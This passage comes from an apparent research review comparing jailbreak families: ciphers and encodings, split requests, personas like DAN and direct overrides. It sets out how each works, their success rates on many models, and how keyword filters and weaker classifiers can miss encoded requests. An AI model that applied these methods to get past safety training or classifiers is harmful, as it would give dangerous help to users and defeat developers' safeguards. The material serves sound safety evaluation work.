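If the two leading hypotheses are right, role and encoding attacks should look different inside a model. A role prompt should outweigh the model's tendency to refuse, whereas an encoded request may never trigger that tendency.

Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, tested ten open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on 200 harmful requests rewritten in three ways: Arabic in Latin letters and digits (Arabizi), Hindi in Latin letters, and English with digits in place of some letters. On average, the models refused 93.2% of the requests in Arabic script but only 25.4% in Arabizi, even though they could often understand the rewritten text. Qwen3-4B, for example, chose the correct meaning of an Arabizi request from four similar options 78.5% of the time but refused only 5% of these requests.

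When the models failed to refuse, they rarely gave harmful answers. In Arabizi, 64.2% of the responses were off topic, and only 1.0% of all 12,000 responses in the study contained specific harmful content. Asking a model to decode the request first and then answer its decoded version increased refusals in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script. For Hindi in Latin letters, Gemma 3 4B's refusal rate rose from 34% to 86%. The models could still refuse these requests but did not use that ability on the encoded text.

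Bin Safi also removed refusal directions found from requests in ordinary script. Removing the Arabic direction made Gemma 2 9B comply with all 17 Arabizi requests it had refused in this test. For English written partly in digits, removing the English direction reversed only 12 of 41 refusals on Gemma and none of 46 on Llama 3.2 3B. These models read that script well, so their refusals apparently depended on something the ordinary English direction did not capture. Directions transferred much better between languages in ordinary script.

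The experiments suggest that the two kinds of attack have partly different effects inside models. Lu and colleagues' persona prompts left the question in plain language and produced relevant, harmful answers. Steering the model towards the assistant persona reduced these answers. Bin Safi's encodings often stopped the models from acting on the meaning of the request. But the studies used different models, requests and measurements, so this is not a controlled comparison. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* also found that the types of jailbreak it studied shared a component, and that a direction taken from one type could help block others.

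The difference may also change as models improve. Gemma 3 27B, the largest model Bin Safi tested, gave relevant answers to 14.0% of the Arabizi requests and specific harmful content for 4.0%, the highest rates of any model on that script. Larger models may read encoded text well enough to answer it, and the harm would then depend more on whether their safety training covers such text.

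## How encoding and splitting attacks work and what their authors reported

In encoding and splitting attacks, the model has to decode the request or put its pieces back together before it can answer. Role and instruction manipulation usually leaves the request in plain words.

The Caesar cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of three turns "saw" into "vdz". If the hypothesis of mismatched generalisation is right, a model that can decode the cipher may not have learned to refuse a coded question about the magician's saw trick. The attacker can also ask for the answer in code and decode it with a simple program. A filter that searches for particular words then won't find them in the question or the answer.

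Attackers can split a word, a sentence or a whole project. With a word or sentence, the model has to join the pieces before it can answer. With a project, no single AI agent needs the whole plan, as in the Hephaestus campaigns that Cisco Talos described.

Encoding and splitting overlap when applied to single words. Giarrusso and colleagues treat a word broken up by punctuation as encoding, and Wei and colleagues count both ciphers and splitting sensitive words as obfuscation.

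### The capability threshold

An encoding attack can work only if the model can read the encoding. Wei and colleagues gave three models the same 32 harmful requests in Base64, asked for answers in Base64, and labelled the responses by hand. They labelled a response unclear if the model went off topic or did not seem to understand the request.

| Model | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
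| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 (3%) | 2 (6%) | 29 (91%) |
| GPT-4 | 11 (34%) | 21 (66%) | 0 |
| Claude v1.3 | 12 (38%) | 18 (56%) | 2 (6%) |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one harmful answer to the encoded requests, the same number as when the team asked plainly. It also failed on a harmless control question, which suggests that it could not follow the code rather than that it was covertly refusing. GPT-4 understood the code well enough to respond clearly every time, and gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests.

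GPT-4 struggled with ROT13, a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13, giving 20 unclear responses and only five harmful ones. Wei and colleagues suggested that a later model might follow ROT13 reliably, which would create another way to attack it.

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) measured how well models could read ciphers separately from how harmful their answers were. Its attack, CipherChat, tells the model to communicate in a cipher, explains the cipher and gives encoded examples of harmful answers. People checked 50 responses per cipher to see whether they made sense. On English requests about crime, 86% of GPT-4's responses made sense in Morse code and 94% in a Caesar cipher, while none of GPT-3.5's made sense in either.

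These figures help explain why the stronger model did worse on safety. The success rate *s* is roughly

*s* = *c* × *u*,

where *c* is the share of responses that make sense and *u* is the share of those that are harmful. With requests written as ASCII codes, which are numbers that stand for characters, *c* was 48% for GPT-3.5 and 100% for GPT-4. The success rates were 37.2% and 68.3%. Dividing *s* by *c* gives a *u* of about 78% for GPT-3.5 and 68% for GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore gave more harmful answers because it understood more of the requests, not because it was less likely to refuse the ones it understood. The calculation is only approximate, since *c* comes from 50 responses and *s* from 199.

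An encoding attack can fail even when the model can read the encoded text. In a similar test, Claude 2 gave sensible responses to 96% of the ASCII requests, and none of those responses were harmful.

Early attacks also depended on codes that the model had learned in pretraining. Yuan and colleagues invented a cipher by scrambling the alphabet at random, but it did not work even with more than ten examples. A year later, Huang, Li and Tang taught newer models random codes within the prompt (*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, 2024). Each code was a bijection, a one-to-one mapping from each letter to another letter, a number or some other string.

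Huang and colleagues adjusted the code's difficulty by choosing how many of the 26 letters to change. On Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, the attack worked best at intermediate difficulty, because the models often refused when few letters changed and produced gibberish when nearly all of them did. An attacker can therefore match the code to the model instead of waiting for a model that knows a particular cipher. On Google's Gemini models, the attack kept improving as the codes got easier.

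As an alternative to mismatched generalisation, the team proposed that translating the code takes up so much of a model's limited computation that it becomes worse at everything else, including recognising harm. Shida and colleagues proposed a similar overload for combined role prompts. In support, the team found that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell as the codes got harder. But a harder code also makes a request look less like anything in safety training, so mismatched generalisation predicts fewer refusals too.

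Splitting, too, requires a model capable enough to remember the pieces and join them correctly. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Jigsaw Puzzles*, sent the pieces of a question in separate messages. When they also broke up individual words, the share of questions that GPT-4o mini answered at least once in five tries fell slightly, from 97.9% to 95.8%. They found that the model often joined the pieces wrongly and gave an irrelevant answer.

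### Encoding as a master key

The same cipher can carry any request, so encoding can serve as a master key, as role manipulation can, although the two work differently.

Yuan and colleagues tested CipherChat on 11 kinds of unsafe content, with 199 requests for each, in English and Chinese. GPT-4 judged the answers, and people who checked its verdicts on the crime requests found them 96.3% accurate. Across all 11 kinds, ASCII codes in English succeeded an average of 72.1% of the time on GPT-4 and 23.7% on GPT-3.5. The best Chinese encoding reached 45.2% on GPT-4 and 17.4% on GPT-3.5. Like Shah and colleagues' persona attack on GPT-4, CipherChat used the system message.

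Huang and colleagues reported higher success rates on newer models, but they allowed many attempts at each of 320 requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Each attempt used a new random code, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. For comparison, they tried 11 earlier codes once each.

| Model | Attempts per request | Random codes | Any of 11 earlier codes |
|---|---|---|---|
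| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 | 82.1% | 39.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 78.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 86.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 64.1% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 59.1% | 28.1% |

GPT-4o mini flagged harmful answers, and people then threw out any that were not practical, specific and factually correct, with an exception for copyright requests. The large number of attempts makes the success rates harder to interpret. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 9.5% chance would be enough to reach 86.3% after 20 tries (1 − 0.905²⁰). The actual chance varies between requests, so 9.5% is not an estimate of the single-attempt rate. Huang and colleagues say only that repeated attempts more than doubled that rate on every model. Part of the advantage over the earlier codes also comes from the extra tries, although one attempt with a random code already beat the other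 attacks on most models.

Trying twenty different codes is unlike using a single master key, but an attacker may not need that many. In a related test, the team used a fixed set of codes with six attempts per request, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 73.8% of the HarmBench requests.

The attack is less convenient than a persona prompt. Each prompt contains a long lesson in the code, so it is roughly 25,000 to 50,000 tokens long, compared with a few hundred for a typical DAN prompt. The attacker also needs software to encode the request and decode the answer. These requirements may be one reason forums mostly shared personas.

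### Reported success rates for splitting

Researchers tested splitting soon after ChatGPT came out. *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (2023) compared language models to computer programs, which can store pieces of text, join them and act on the result. Kang, Li and colleagues wrote 25 scenarios covering hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product promotion. They counted an attack as successful if it triggered neither OpenAI's input filter nor its output filter and the answer was not useless.

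Kang and colleagues reported a 92% success rate for splitting, but the figure is less precise than it sounds because it represents 11 of only 12 scenarios. They started with 25 and excluded the 13 that worked as plain requests, including all the scams and product promotions. They adjusted the prompts as they went, though each took fewer than ten attempts to write. OpenAI later blocked many of the prompts, but altered versions still worked.

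*DrAttack* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) automated the splitting. It divides a request into phrases by grammar and uses a harmless example to show the model how such phrases fit together. It also tries synonyms for the phrases, so it can send several versions of a request. The test requests came from AdvBench, another public set of harmful instructions, and both people and a GPT model judged the answers.

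| Model | Success rate, judged by people | Success rate, judged by GPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 63% |
| Gemini Pro | 80% | 79% |
| Claude 1 | 47% | 48% |
| Claude 2 | 26% | 27% |
| Llama 2 13B | 44% | 62% |

The paper's headline figure is an 80% success rate on GPT-4. Li and colleagues attribute the lower success rates under the GPT judge to disclaimers that some models added at the end of harmful answers, which misled the judge. This doesn't explain the result for Llama 2 13B, where the GPT judge counted more successes than people did. Under both human and GPT judging, the success rate on Claude 2 was about a third of that on Gemini Pro.

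The team also looked for direct evidence that splitting hides harm by measuring how likely Llama 2 and Vicuna were to begin a response with the words of a refusal. This probability dropped sharply when the request was in fragments. The result fits their explanation, but the probability could also drop if the models did not understand the fragments.

Yang and colleagues reported the highest figure. On average across five models, 93.76% of their 189 harmful questions got at least one harmful answer in five tries. The average success rate per try was 77.3%. They judged the answers with Llama Guard 3, a safeguard classifier, and made only a small comparison with human judgement. Angell and colleagues warn that weaker judges often count an answer as a success merely because it is not a refusal.

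Sending the pieces in separate messages made the attack much more successful on some models. When Yang and colleagues put all the pieces in one message, the success rate per try fell from 66.8% to 10.9% on GPT-4o, but only from 93.7% to 90.5% on GPT-4 Turbo. A benchmark that allows only one message, such as MLCommons's, could therefore miss much of the danger from splitting.

Splitting can also be reusable, since Yang and colleagues used the same opening instructions for every question and had GPT-4 split the questions automatically.

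### Separating the disguise from the instructions

Nearly all these attacks also use role or instruction manipulation. The splitting prompts that Kang and colleagues used included a claim about an AI with no special filtering. Li and colleagues found that DrAttack worked better when the answer in its harmless example opened agreeably. Wei and colleagues used similar openings to test competing objectives. The success rate of a combined attack therefore does not show how much the encoding or splitting contributed.

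CipherChat provides an unusually clear test, because Yuan and colleagues also tried a version with no cipher. It told the model that it was an expert in an unnamed "Cipher Code" but kept everything in plain language. They then removed parts of each prompt. These are the results for English crime requests on GPT-4:

| Code | Full prompt | Without the role instructions | Without harmful examples | With harmless examples instead |
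|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse | 55.3% | 60.8% | Hardly any sensible responses | 39.7% |
| Caesar | 73.4% | 52.8% | Hardly any sensible responses | 25.6% |
| ASCII | 68.3% | 57.8% | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| None | 70.9% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

The version without a cipher, which used ordinary language for input and output, did about as well as the best real ciphers, so the full prompt's success rate is not evidence that encoding was necessary. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model has a "secret cipher" of its own, but a simpler explanation is that the false setting and harmful examples made a harmful answer look like the expected continuation. The wording of the setting still mattered, as the success rate fell to 1.0% when the team replaced "Cipher Code" with "English".

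The other columns show that real ciphers have an effect of their own. Without the role instructions, all three ciphers still worked more than half the time, while the plain-language version almost stopped working. With harmless examples, which teach the code without encouraging harm, the Caesar cipher still succeeded on 25.6% of requests and Morse on 39.7%, compared with none when the team asked plainly. These rates are better estimates of what the ciphers added than the headline rates, though the prompts still contained the role. ASCII's success depended almost entirely on the harmful examples.

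Wei and colleagues started with Base64 encoding and added instructions to it. Base64 alone succeeded on 34% of requests on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude v1.3. Adding an instruction to begin agreeably and rules against refusing raised the rates to 56% and 66%, and further instructions about style, format and setting raised them to 94% and 81%. On 317 requests that the team had not seen while designing the attack, this last version succeeded 93% and 87% of the time, so it was a master key for both models. It did not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not read the encoded part.

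For splitting, Yang and colleagues tried their instructions with the harmful question left whole. The table gives the success rate per try.

| Model | Asked plainly | Instructions, question whole | Instructions, question split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0% | 37.8% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.6% | 27.7% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.9% | 91.6% | 93.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 6.6% | 66.8% |
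| GPT-4o mini | 4.0% | 61.6% | 86.6% |

Splitting added only two percentage points on GPT-4 Turbo, so instruction manipulation accounts for nearly all of that result. On GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, splitting added about 60 points. Which technique mattered more therefore depended on the model, even with the same instructions and questions.

The instructions required each answer to open with a disclaimer and told the model not to write out the question it had reassembled. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused much more often when it was allowed to write out the question. Bin Safi saw a similar effect when models decoded a request before answering it. In both cases, the model was more likely to refuse once the harmful request appeared in full as ordinary text.

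### Results on newer models

The rates from 2023 no longer hold for the same ciphers on some leading models. *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* (2026) retested several attacks on four models that were current in early 2026, using requests from the public JailbreakBench set. It counted an answer as a success only if GPT-4o gave it the top harm score. CipherChat failed completely on two of the models. ArtPrompt, which draws sensitive words as pictures made of characters, did little better. CodeChameleon, which hides the request inside a programming task, still worked well on three of the four.

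| Attack | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CipherChat | 0.0% | 0.0% | 29.7% | 7.7% |
| ArtPrompt | 0.0% | 0.3% | 12.7% | 11.7% |
| CodeChameleon | 12.3% | 69.3% | 71.0% | 51.7% |

GPT-5.2 resisted CipherChat but not CodeChameleon, so it had not become resistant to disguised requests in general. It may have learned to handle particular codes, or to recognise well-known prompts, as OpenAI's November 2023 safeguard seems to have done with persona prompts.

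Some of these figures are uncertain. A second automated judge put CipherChat's rate on Grok 4.1 at 49.0% instead of 7.7%, and its results varied widely between runs. But both judges put CipherChat's rate at or near zero on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

Experienced attackers still use ciphers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tests 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experts who had attacked deployed safeguards for Anthropic's bug bounty or for government institutes in Britain and the United States. Nineteen of them use ciphers. All 28 are fixed templates that work with any request without another model's help, and some combine several techniques. The researchers chose the collection for broad coverage, so 19 in 28 is not an estimate of how often attackers use ciphers. In the Cisco Talos logs, by contrast, attackers mostly claimed to have permission and used no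 sophisticated encoding.

The difference may reflect the defenses each group had to get past. A claim of permission can persuade a model while leaving the harmful request readable to a separate classifier, whereas a cipher can hide the request from both. Wei and colleagues warned in 2023 that a safeguard less capable than the model it protects might be unable to read text that the model can. In September 2026, *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* reported that cipher attacks worked through the ordinary interfaces of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and that harmfulness classifiers had not stopped the examples on the Claude and GPT models.

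There seems to be no comparable retest of DrAttack or Jigsaw Puzzles on models from 2026, so their high success rates apply only to the models of 2023 and 2024. The Hephaestus attackers split whole projects, so their success is little evidence of whether a current model would reassemble a harmful question from fragments and answer it.

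## Success rates when all attacks face the same test

Most inventors of encoding and splitting attacks chose their own requests and judges, so their success rates cannot show which family works best. Four studies tested several families under the same conditions. Role prompts beat encoding in most of these comparisons, but the ranking varied by model. In the most recent test, telling a model to ignore its rules worked about as badly as encoding.

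| Test | Asked plainly | Role | Instruction | Encoding | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 | 3% | 75% | 53% | 34% | 34% |
| Wei and colleagues, Claude v1.3 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 38% | 59% |
| Giarrusso and colleagues, one 7B model | 6.4% | 15.1% | 11.0% | 9.4% | 13.1%, with other techniques |
| Maple and colleagues, eight open-weight models | 11.1% | 35.7% | 12.0–14.9% | 12.0–14.9% | – |
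| Xu and colleagues, ten models | – | 52.2%, mixed with instruction | See role | 27.4% | 25.6% |

A dash means the study gives no separate figure. For Wei and colleagues, the table gives the result for the most successful prompt of each kind. Their instruction prompts told the model it was running in a developer mode.

The percentages can be compared within a row but not within a column, because each team used different requests and defined success differently. Wei and colleagues used 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, read the answers themselves, and counted any harmful answer that was on topic. Xu and colleagues took requests from HarmBench and used an automated judge. Maple and colleagues used 264 requests and had a group of language models judge the answers by the standard of an existing general safety benchmark. In Giarrusso and colleagues' challenge, students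 wrote their own prompts for nine set tasks.

### The order changes with the model

Wei and colleagues found the sharpest reversal in which attack worked better. Their best persona prompt, one of the most popular on Jailbreak Chat, got harmful answers to 24 of the 32 requests on GPT-4 and to none on Claude v1.3. The splitting attack, in which GPT-4 picked out the sensitive words and a program broke them up, got 11 from GPT-4 and 19 from Claude. Both models received the same requests and prompts, so the difference must come from the models.

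With only 32 requests, chance could explain some of the smaller gaps. Splitting beat Base64 on Claude by 22 percentage points, give or take about 24. The persona beat Base64 on GPT-4 by 41 points, give or take about 22, which is much less likely to be chance. The persona result also held on the team's larger set of 317 requests, where the same prompt succeeded 86% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude.

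The team's strongest combination of Base64 and added instructions had a higher success rate than any single technique (94% on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude). An attacker who tried all 28 of the team's attacks would have got at least one harmful answer to each of the 32 requests on either model. The ranking of attack families therefore matters most to someone who wants to reuse one prompt.

The position of a prompt also mattered. Wei and colleagues found that another popular persona failed on all 32 requests to GPT-4 when it was in the user's message but succeeded on 17 when it was in the system message. Microsoft later saw the same pattern with Skeleton Key. A study that puts its personas in the system message and its ciphers in the user's message would therefore give the personas an unfair advantage.

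Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, and four of the attacks are relevant to this comparison. GPTFuzzer starts from ready-made jailbreak prompts, which mostly use personas and false rules, and searches for variations that work. Yuan and colleagues' CipherChat encodes the request, and Li and colleagues' DrAttack splits it into parts. CodeAttacker puts the request inside a programming task.

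| Model | GPTFuzzer | CipherChat | DrAttack | CodeAttacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.5% | 9.5% | 26.5% | 49.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.5% | 14.0% | 37.0% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.0% | 20.5% | 15.5% | 57.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.0% | 68.0% | 25.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 15.5% | 13.0% | 49.0% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.5% | 40.0% | 49.5% | 56.0% |
| o1-mini | 9.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 33.0% |
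| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0% | 42.5% | 2.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.0% | 15.5% | 3.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 56.0% | 50.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |

GPTFuzzer's ready-made prompts beat both CipherChat's ciphers and DrAttack's splitting on eight of the ten models. The exceptions were Qwen 2.5 Max, where DrAttack did best of the three, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where CipherChat succeeded on 42.5% of requests and GPTFuzzer on 1.0%.

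Like Claude v1.3 about two years earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted popular personas but answered encoded requests. Anthropic may have kept training its models against role-play while covering ciphers less thoroughly. If so, it had closed much of that gap by early 2026, when CipherChat failed completely on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Shah and colleagues' results for Claude 2 show that Claude models have not resisted every persona.

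CodeAttacker averaged 54.6%, slightly higher than GPTFuzzer, and was far more consistent. Its success rate never fell below 28%, whereas GPTFuzzer's ranged from 1.0% to 92.5%. An attacker who doesn't know which model is behind a product might prefer CodeAttacker.

### Personas, plain overrides and wrappers

Popular prompts such as DAN combine a role with false rules, so testing them cannot show how well false rules work alone. Maple and colleagues came closer to separating the two in their October 2026 MLCommons benchmark. They ran eleven known attacks on three smaller models, from Google, Liquid AI and Alibaba, and five larger ones, from DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. They put each attack in one category by its main mechanism.

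Role-play and template attacks got improper answers 35.7% of the time. Wrappers and schemas, which place a request inside a structured format such as JSON, reached 32.8%. Rates were between 12.0% and 14.9% for direct overrides, encoding and Unicode tricks, and two kinds of perturbation, which change the wording or spelling but keep the meaning. The models answered improperly 11.08% of the time without any attack, so a direct override added at most about four points.

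Role and instruction manipulation should therefore have separate scores, even though users tend to combine them. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, rules and instructions had a much larger effect inside a scenario than when added to a bare request, which suggests why an override is weak by itself. A command to ignore the rules also has a familiar form, so developers can easily include examples of it in safety training. The developer-mode prompts in Wei and colleagues' study did much better on GPT-4, but they were long scripts written for 2023 models, not bare commands.

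The result for wrappers complicates the comparison with encoding. Maple and colleagues' taxonomy groups wrappers with encoding and Unicode tricks, and role-play with direct overrides. If the two categories in each family are weighted equally, the average success rate is between 22% and 24% for the encoding family and between 24% and 25% for the role-play family. Reporting only these averages would show almost no difference between the families, although the rates within each family differ by a factor of more than two.

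Like Policy Puppetry's imitation configuration file, a wrapper makes the request look like a different kind of text, usually while leaving it readable. If wrappers count as instruction manipulation, encoding does poorly and instruction manipulation sometimes does well, but under the taxonomy, which counts them as encoding, some forms of encoding work nearly as well as role-play. CodeAttacker's results support the narrower claim that a structured task around a request can be as effective as a persona. CodeChameleon, another attack that uses programming tasks, also supports this claim, since it succeeded on three of four leading models in early 2026.

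The benchmark provides little evidence about splitting. In its methodology paper, Maple and colleagues place "fragment recombination" in a separate family for attacks that depend on how the parts of a prompt fit together. This family also includes harmless framing around a harmful request and the mixing of safe and unsafe passages. Maple and colleagues dropped their one attack based on framing and deception from the results because the automated judge could not handle it. They also keep every attack's identity secret to stop developers from training on the test. So there is no published figure for splitting alone. The benchmark also limits each attack to one message, which excludes attacks that send the pieces in separate messages.

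### What the resilience gap measures

Maple and colleagues' main measure is the resilience gap, the rise in improper answers under attack. For the whole benchmark, it was

18.65% − 11.08% = 7.57 percentage points.

The gap measures how much the attacks changed a model's behaviour, not how safe the model is. Suppose one model gives improper answers to 2% of plain requests and 20% of attacked ones, while another goes from 25% to 30%. The first model's gap is 18 points and the second's is 5, but the second gives more improper answers in both conditions. A model that already gives improper answers to many plain requests also has less room for its rate to rise under attack.

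The 11.08% baseline partly reflects how Maple and colleagues chose the requests. They put about 12,000 public test prompts to 12 models and kept those that at least two had answered improperly, so some models will answer these requests without a jailbreak. From this set, they favoured requests that most of the models had handled safely, then had two people choose short, clear ones that would be easy to rewrite.

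Nearly all of the average gap came from the smaller models. The three with 31 billion parameters or fewer had gaps averaging about 21 points. If each model counts equally, the five larger ones must have averaged slightly below zero to bring the average across all eight to 7.57. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 all had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer improper answers under attack than when asked plainly. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points.

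A negative gap has several possible causes. The model might recognise the jailbreak and refuse, like the version of GPT-3.5 that would not add 1 and 1 when the question came with a blocked prompt. It might fail to understand a rewritten request and give a harmless answer. The judge might also misread an unusual answer. Maple and colleagues could not tell which had happened.

The mixture of models also affects the rates for each kind of attack. A direct override could make small models noticeably worse and large models slightly better, leaving an average close to the baseline. The 35.7% for role-play could come mostly from three small models or be similar across all eight. Maple and colleagues withheld the results for individual models by type of attack because they could not give reliable margins of error. Without those results, the benchmark can support a ranking of attacks for this group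 of models, but not for the strongest among them.

### How much the judge could change the ranking

Maple and colleagues checked the automated judge against human labels and found that it missed 16.4% of the improper answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the acceptable ones. They had tuned it to miss as few harmful answers as possible, which tends to produce more false alarms.

A reader might try to use these error rates to correct the benchmark's results. If *p* is the true share of improper answers, the judge should report

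0.836*p* + 0.379(1 − *p*) = 0.379 + 0.457*p*.

Even if no answer were improper, this formula would give 37.9%, more than twice the judge's 18.65% rate under attack. Setting the formula equal to 18.65% and solving for *p* gives about −42%, which is impossible. The judge's false-alarm rate must therefore have been far lower in the benchmark than in the check, so the check's error rates cannot be used to correct the benchmark results.

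The mix of answers probably explains the difference. Clear refusals are easy to judge, so a set with fewer refusals and more ambiguous answers would produce more errors. The check used 859 answers from 12 models, produced with 15 requests and ten attacks. The human labels also had limits. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers, and one person labelled the other 819. The nine agreed well on the final verdict (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less on whether an answer treated harmful behaviour as acceptable (0.54) or gave practical help with it (0.63).

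The ranking could still be right if the judge made the same errors on every kind of attack, but it may not have, because stories, code and encoded text are different to judge. An answer also counts as improper if it endorses harmful behaviour without giving practical help, which a character in a story can easily do. If the judge had wrongly flagged 37.9% of acceptable answers to role-play prompts, it would have reported a rate above 35.7% even if no answers were improper.

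Maple and colleagues anticipated this problem in February 2026, when they wrote that overall accuracy could hide a judge's weaknesses on particular attacks and that a future benchmark should measure the judge's reliability for each family. The October results give only overall error rates. Sampling error is a much smaller concern. If a category contained one attack and the team tried it with every request on every model, its rate would be based on 2,112 answers (264 × 8). Random variation in a rate like 35.7% would then be about two percentage points either way.

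The other studies make it less likely that role-play's whole lead came from the judge. Wei and colleagues read the models' answers themselves and still found that the best persona prompt far outperformed Base64 on GPT-4. Xu and colleagues used a different automated judge and found large advantages for ready-made prompts on several models. But the two studies tested only one of the MLCommons benchmark's eight models, Qwen 2.5 7B, so they are better evidence that role-play leads than of how large its lead is.

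### Small gaps and overlapping labels

Giarrusso and colleagues studied what people do when they can choose and mix their own techniques. In two-hour sessions, 48 master's students at Sapienza University attacked Minerva 7B, a model trained on Italian and English text. Most wrote in Italian. Some tasks were ordinary jailbreaks, such as getting information that could cause physical harm. Other tasks, which Damianakis and Psounis would classify as injections, involved getting the model to reveal a hidden word or parts of the system message.

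The students produced 1,364 dialogues, with about three attacking messages in each, and 185 succeeded. The researchers labelled the techniques by hand:

| Technique | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated triggers | 12 of 51 | 23.5% |
| Misleading the model through context | 34 of 198 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 105 of 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 36 of 250 | 14.4% |
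| Overload, including splitting | 38 of 289 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 74 of 624 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 11 of 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 13 of 139 | 9.4% |
| None | 7 of 110 | 6.4% |

Impersonation and fiction beat encoding by 5.7 percentage points. The usual 95% margin for a difference between two rates is

1.96 × √(0.151 × 0.849/696 + 0.094 × 0.906/139) ≈ 0.055,

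or 5.5 points. The true difference could therefore be almost nothing or as much as 11 points. The formula also treats every dialogue as an independent trial. That isn't quite right here, because each student produced many dialogues and some were branches of the same conversation. The real margin is probably wider.

The labels also overlap, so the counts for the seven main families add up to 2,296, far more than the number of dialogues. If a student asked a fictional hacker an encoded question, the dialogue would count under both impersonation and encoding, whether it succeeded or failed. The success rates being compared are therefore partly based on the same dialogues.

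The gap between impersonation and encoding would shrink further if machine-generated triggers counted as encoding. Giarrusso and colleagues classify trigger phrases as encoding in their taxonomy but report results for machine-generated triggers separately. Including those dialogues would raise the encoding family's success rate to 13.2% (25 of 190), 1.9 points behind impersonation.

Impersonation and fiction did 8.7 points better than no technique, give or take 5.3. Encoding did 3.0 points better, give or take 6.7, so the challenge provides no good evidence that it helped. However, the students who used no technique may have worked on different tasks from those who used one, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. On the easiest, which was to break an arbitrary rule in the system message, 48% of attempts succeeded.

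DAN succeeded in 7 of 22 dialogues, about twice the rate for impersonation and fiction as a whole. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 16% to 53%. Telling the model how to begin its answer, or adding a false start to the conversation, succeeded in 31.1% of the dialogues where students tried it. Combining this technique with a mixture of legitimate and harmful goals succeeded in 6 of 20 dialogues. These results fit the competing objectives hypothesis better than the idea that either role-play or encoding is simply the stronger attack, but they come from one small model.

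The figure for splitting, 13.1%, is the least informative in the table because it is an average over the whole overload family. That family also includes mathematical puzzles, distracting instructions, requests for harmful code, and very long prompts.

### Which attacks the researchers chose

A test of one cipher against one persona shows which of those two attacks works better, but the result may not hold for encoding and role-manipulation attacks in general. The examples researchers choose can determine which family appears more successful.

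Wei and colleagues took four personas and false-rule prompts from the top of Jailbreak Chat's rankings, after thousands of users had already discarded less effective alternatives. Most of the team's encoding attacks had not gone through comparable selection. Yu and colleagues' averages of 20% to 29% suggest that a typical persona prompt would have done much worse than 75%. A cipher might also have had a higher success rate if someone had spent as long improving it.

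Maple and colleagues reduced this problem by trying several settings for every attack on about 15 practice requests and keeping those that worked best on three development models. This gave each attack a chance to perform well, but it favoured attacks suited to those three models. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the eight models in the final test and helped generate the prompts for one attack. The team acknowledged that this might have exaggerated Qwen's resilience gap.

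They could not always reproduce the success rates that the attacks' inventors reported. They blamed differences in the models and in the definition of success, since some papers count an attack as successful as soon as the model stops refusing. In Xu and colleagues' test, for example, DrAttack succeeded 26.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 78% to 84% in Li and colleagues' paper. The two teams used different requests and judges, and may have used different versions of the model.

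The attacks also used different numbers of tokens. On Llama 3 8B, CipherChat used an average of about 3,900 tokens per harmful goal, because it sends a fixed prompt. GPTFuzzer used about 16,000, since it keeps changing its prompts in response to the model's answers. Part of GPTFuzzer's lead over CipherChat therefore comes from extra attempts. Extra attempts don't explain its lead over DrAttack, which used about 13,700 tokens and had roughly half of GPTFuzzer's average success rate.

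This distinction matters for a master key, which is supposed to work without a new search. Xu and colleagues generated prompts on four models and then tried them on three others from Google, Alibaba and Meta, with 3 to 27 billion parameters. GPTFuzzer's prompts succeeded 7.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for DrAttack and 3.7% for CipherChat. The large advantage of ready-made prompts disappeared when the attacker could not adapt them to the target. A set of prompts based on persuasion succeeded 35.8% of the time, so readable attacks can transfer well. GPTFuzzer's search may have fitted its prompts too closely to particular models.

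### Readability, age and longer conversations

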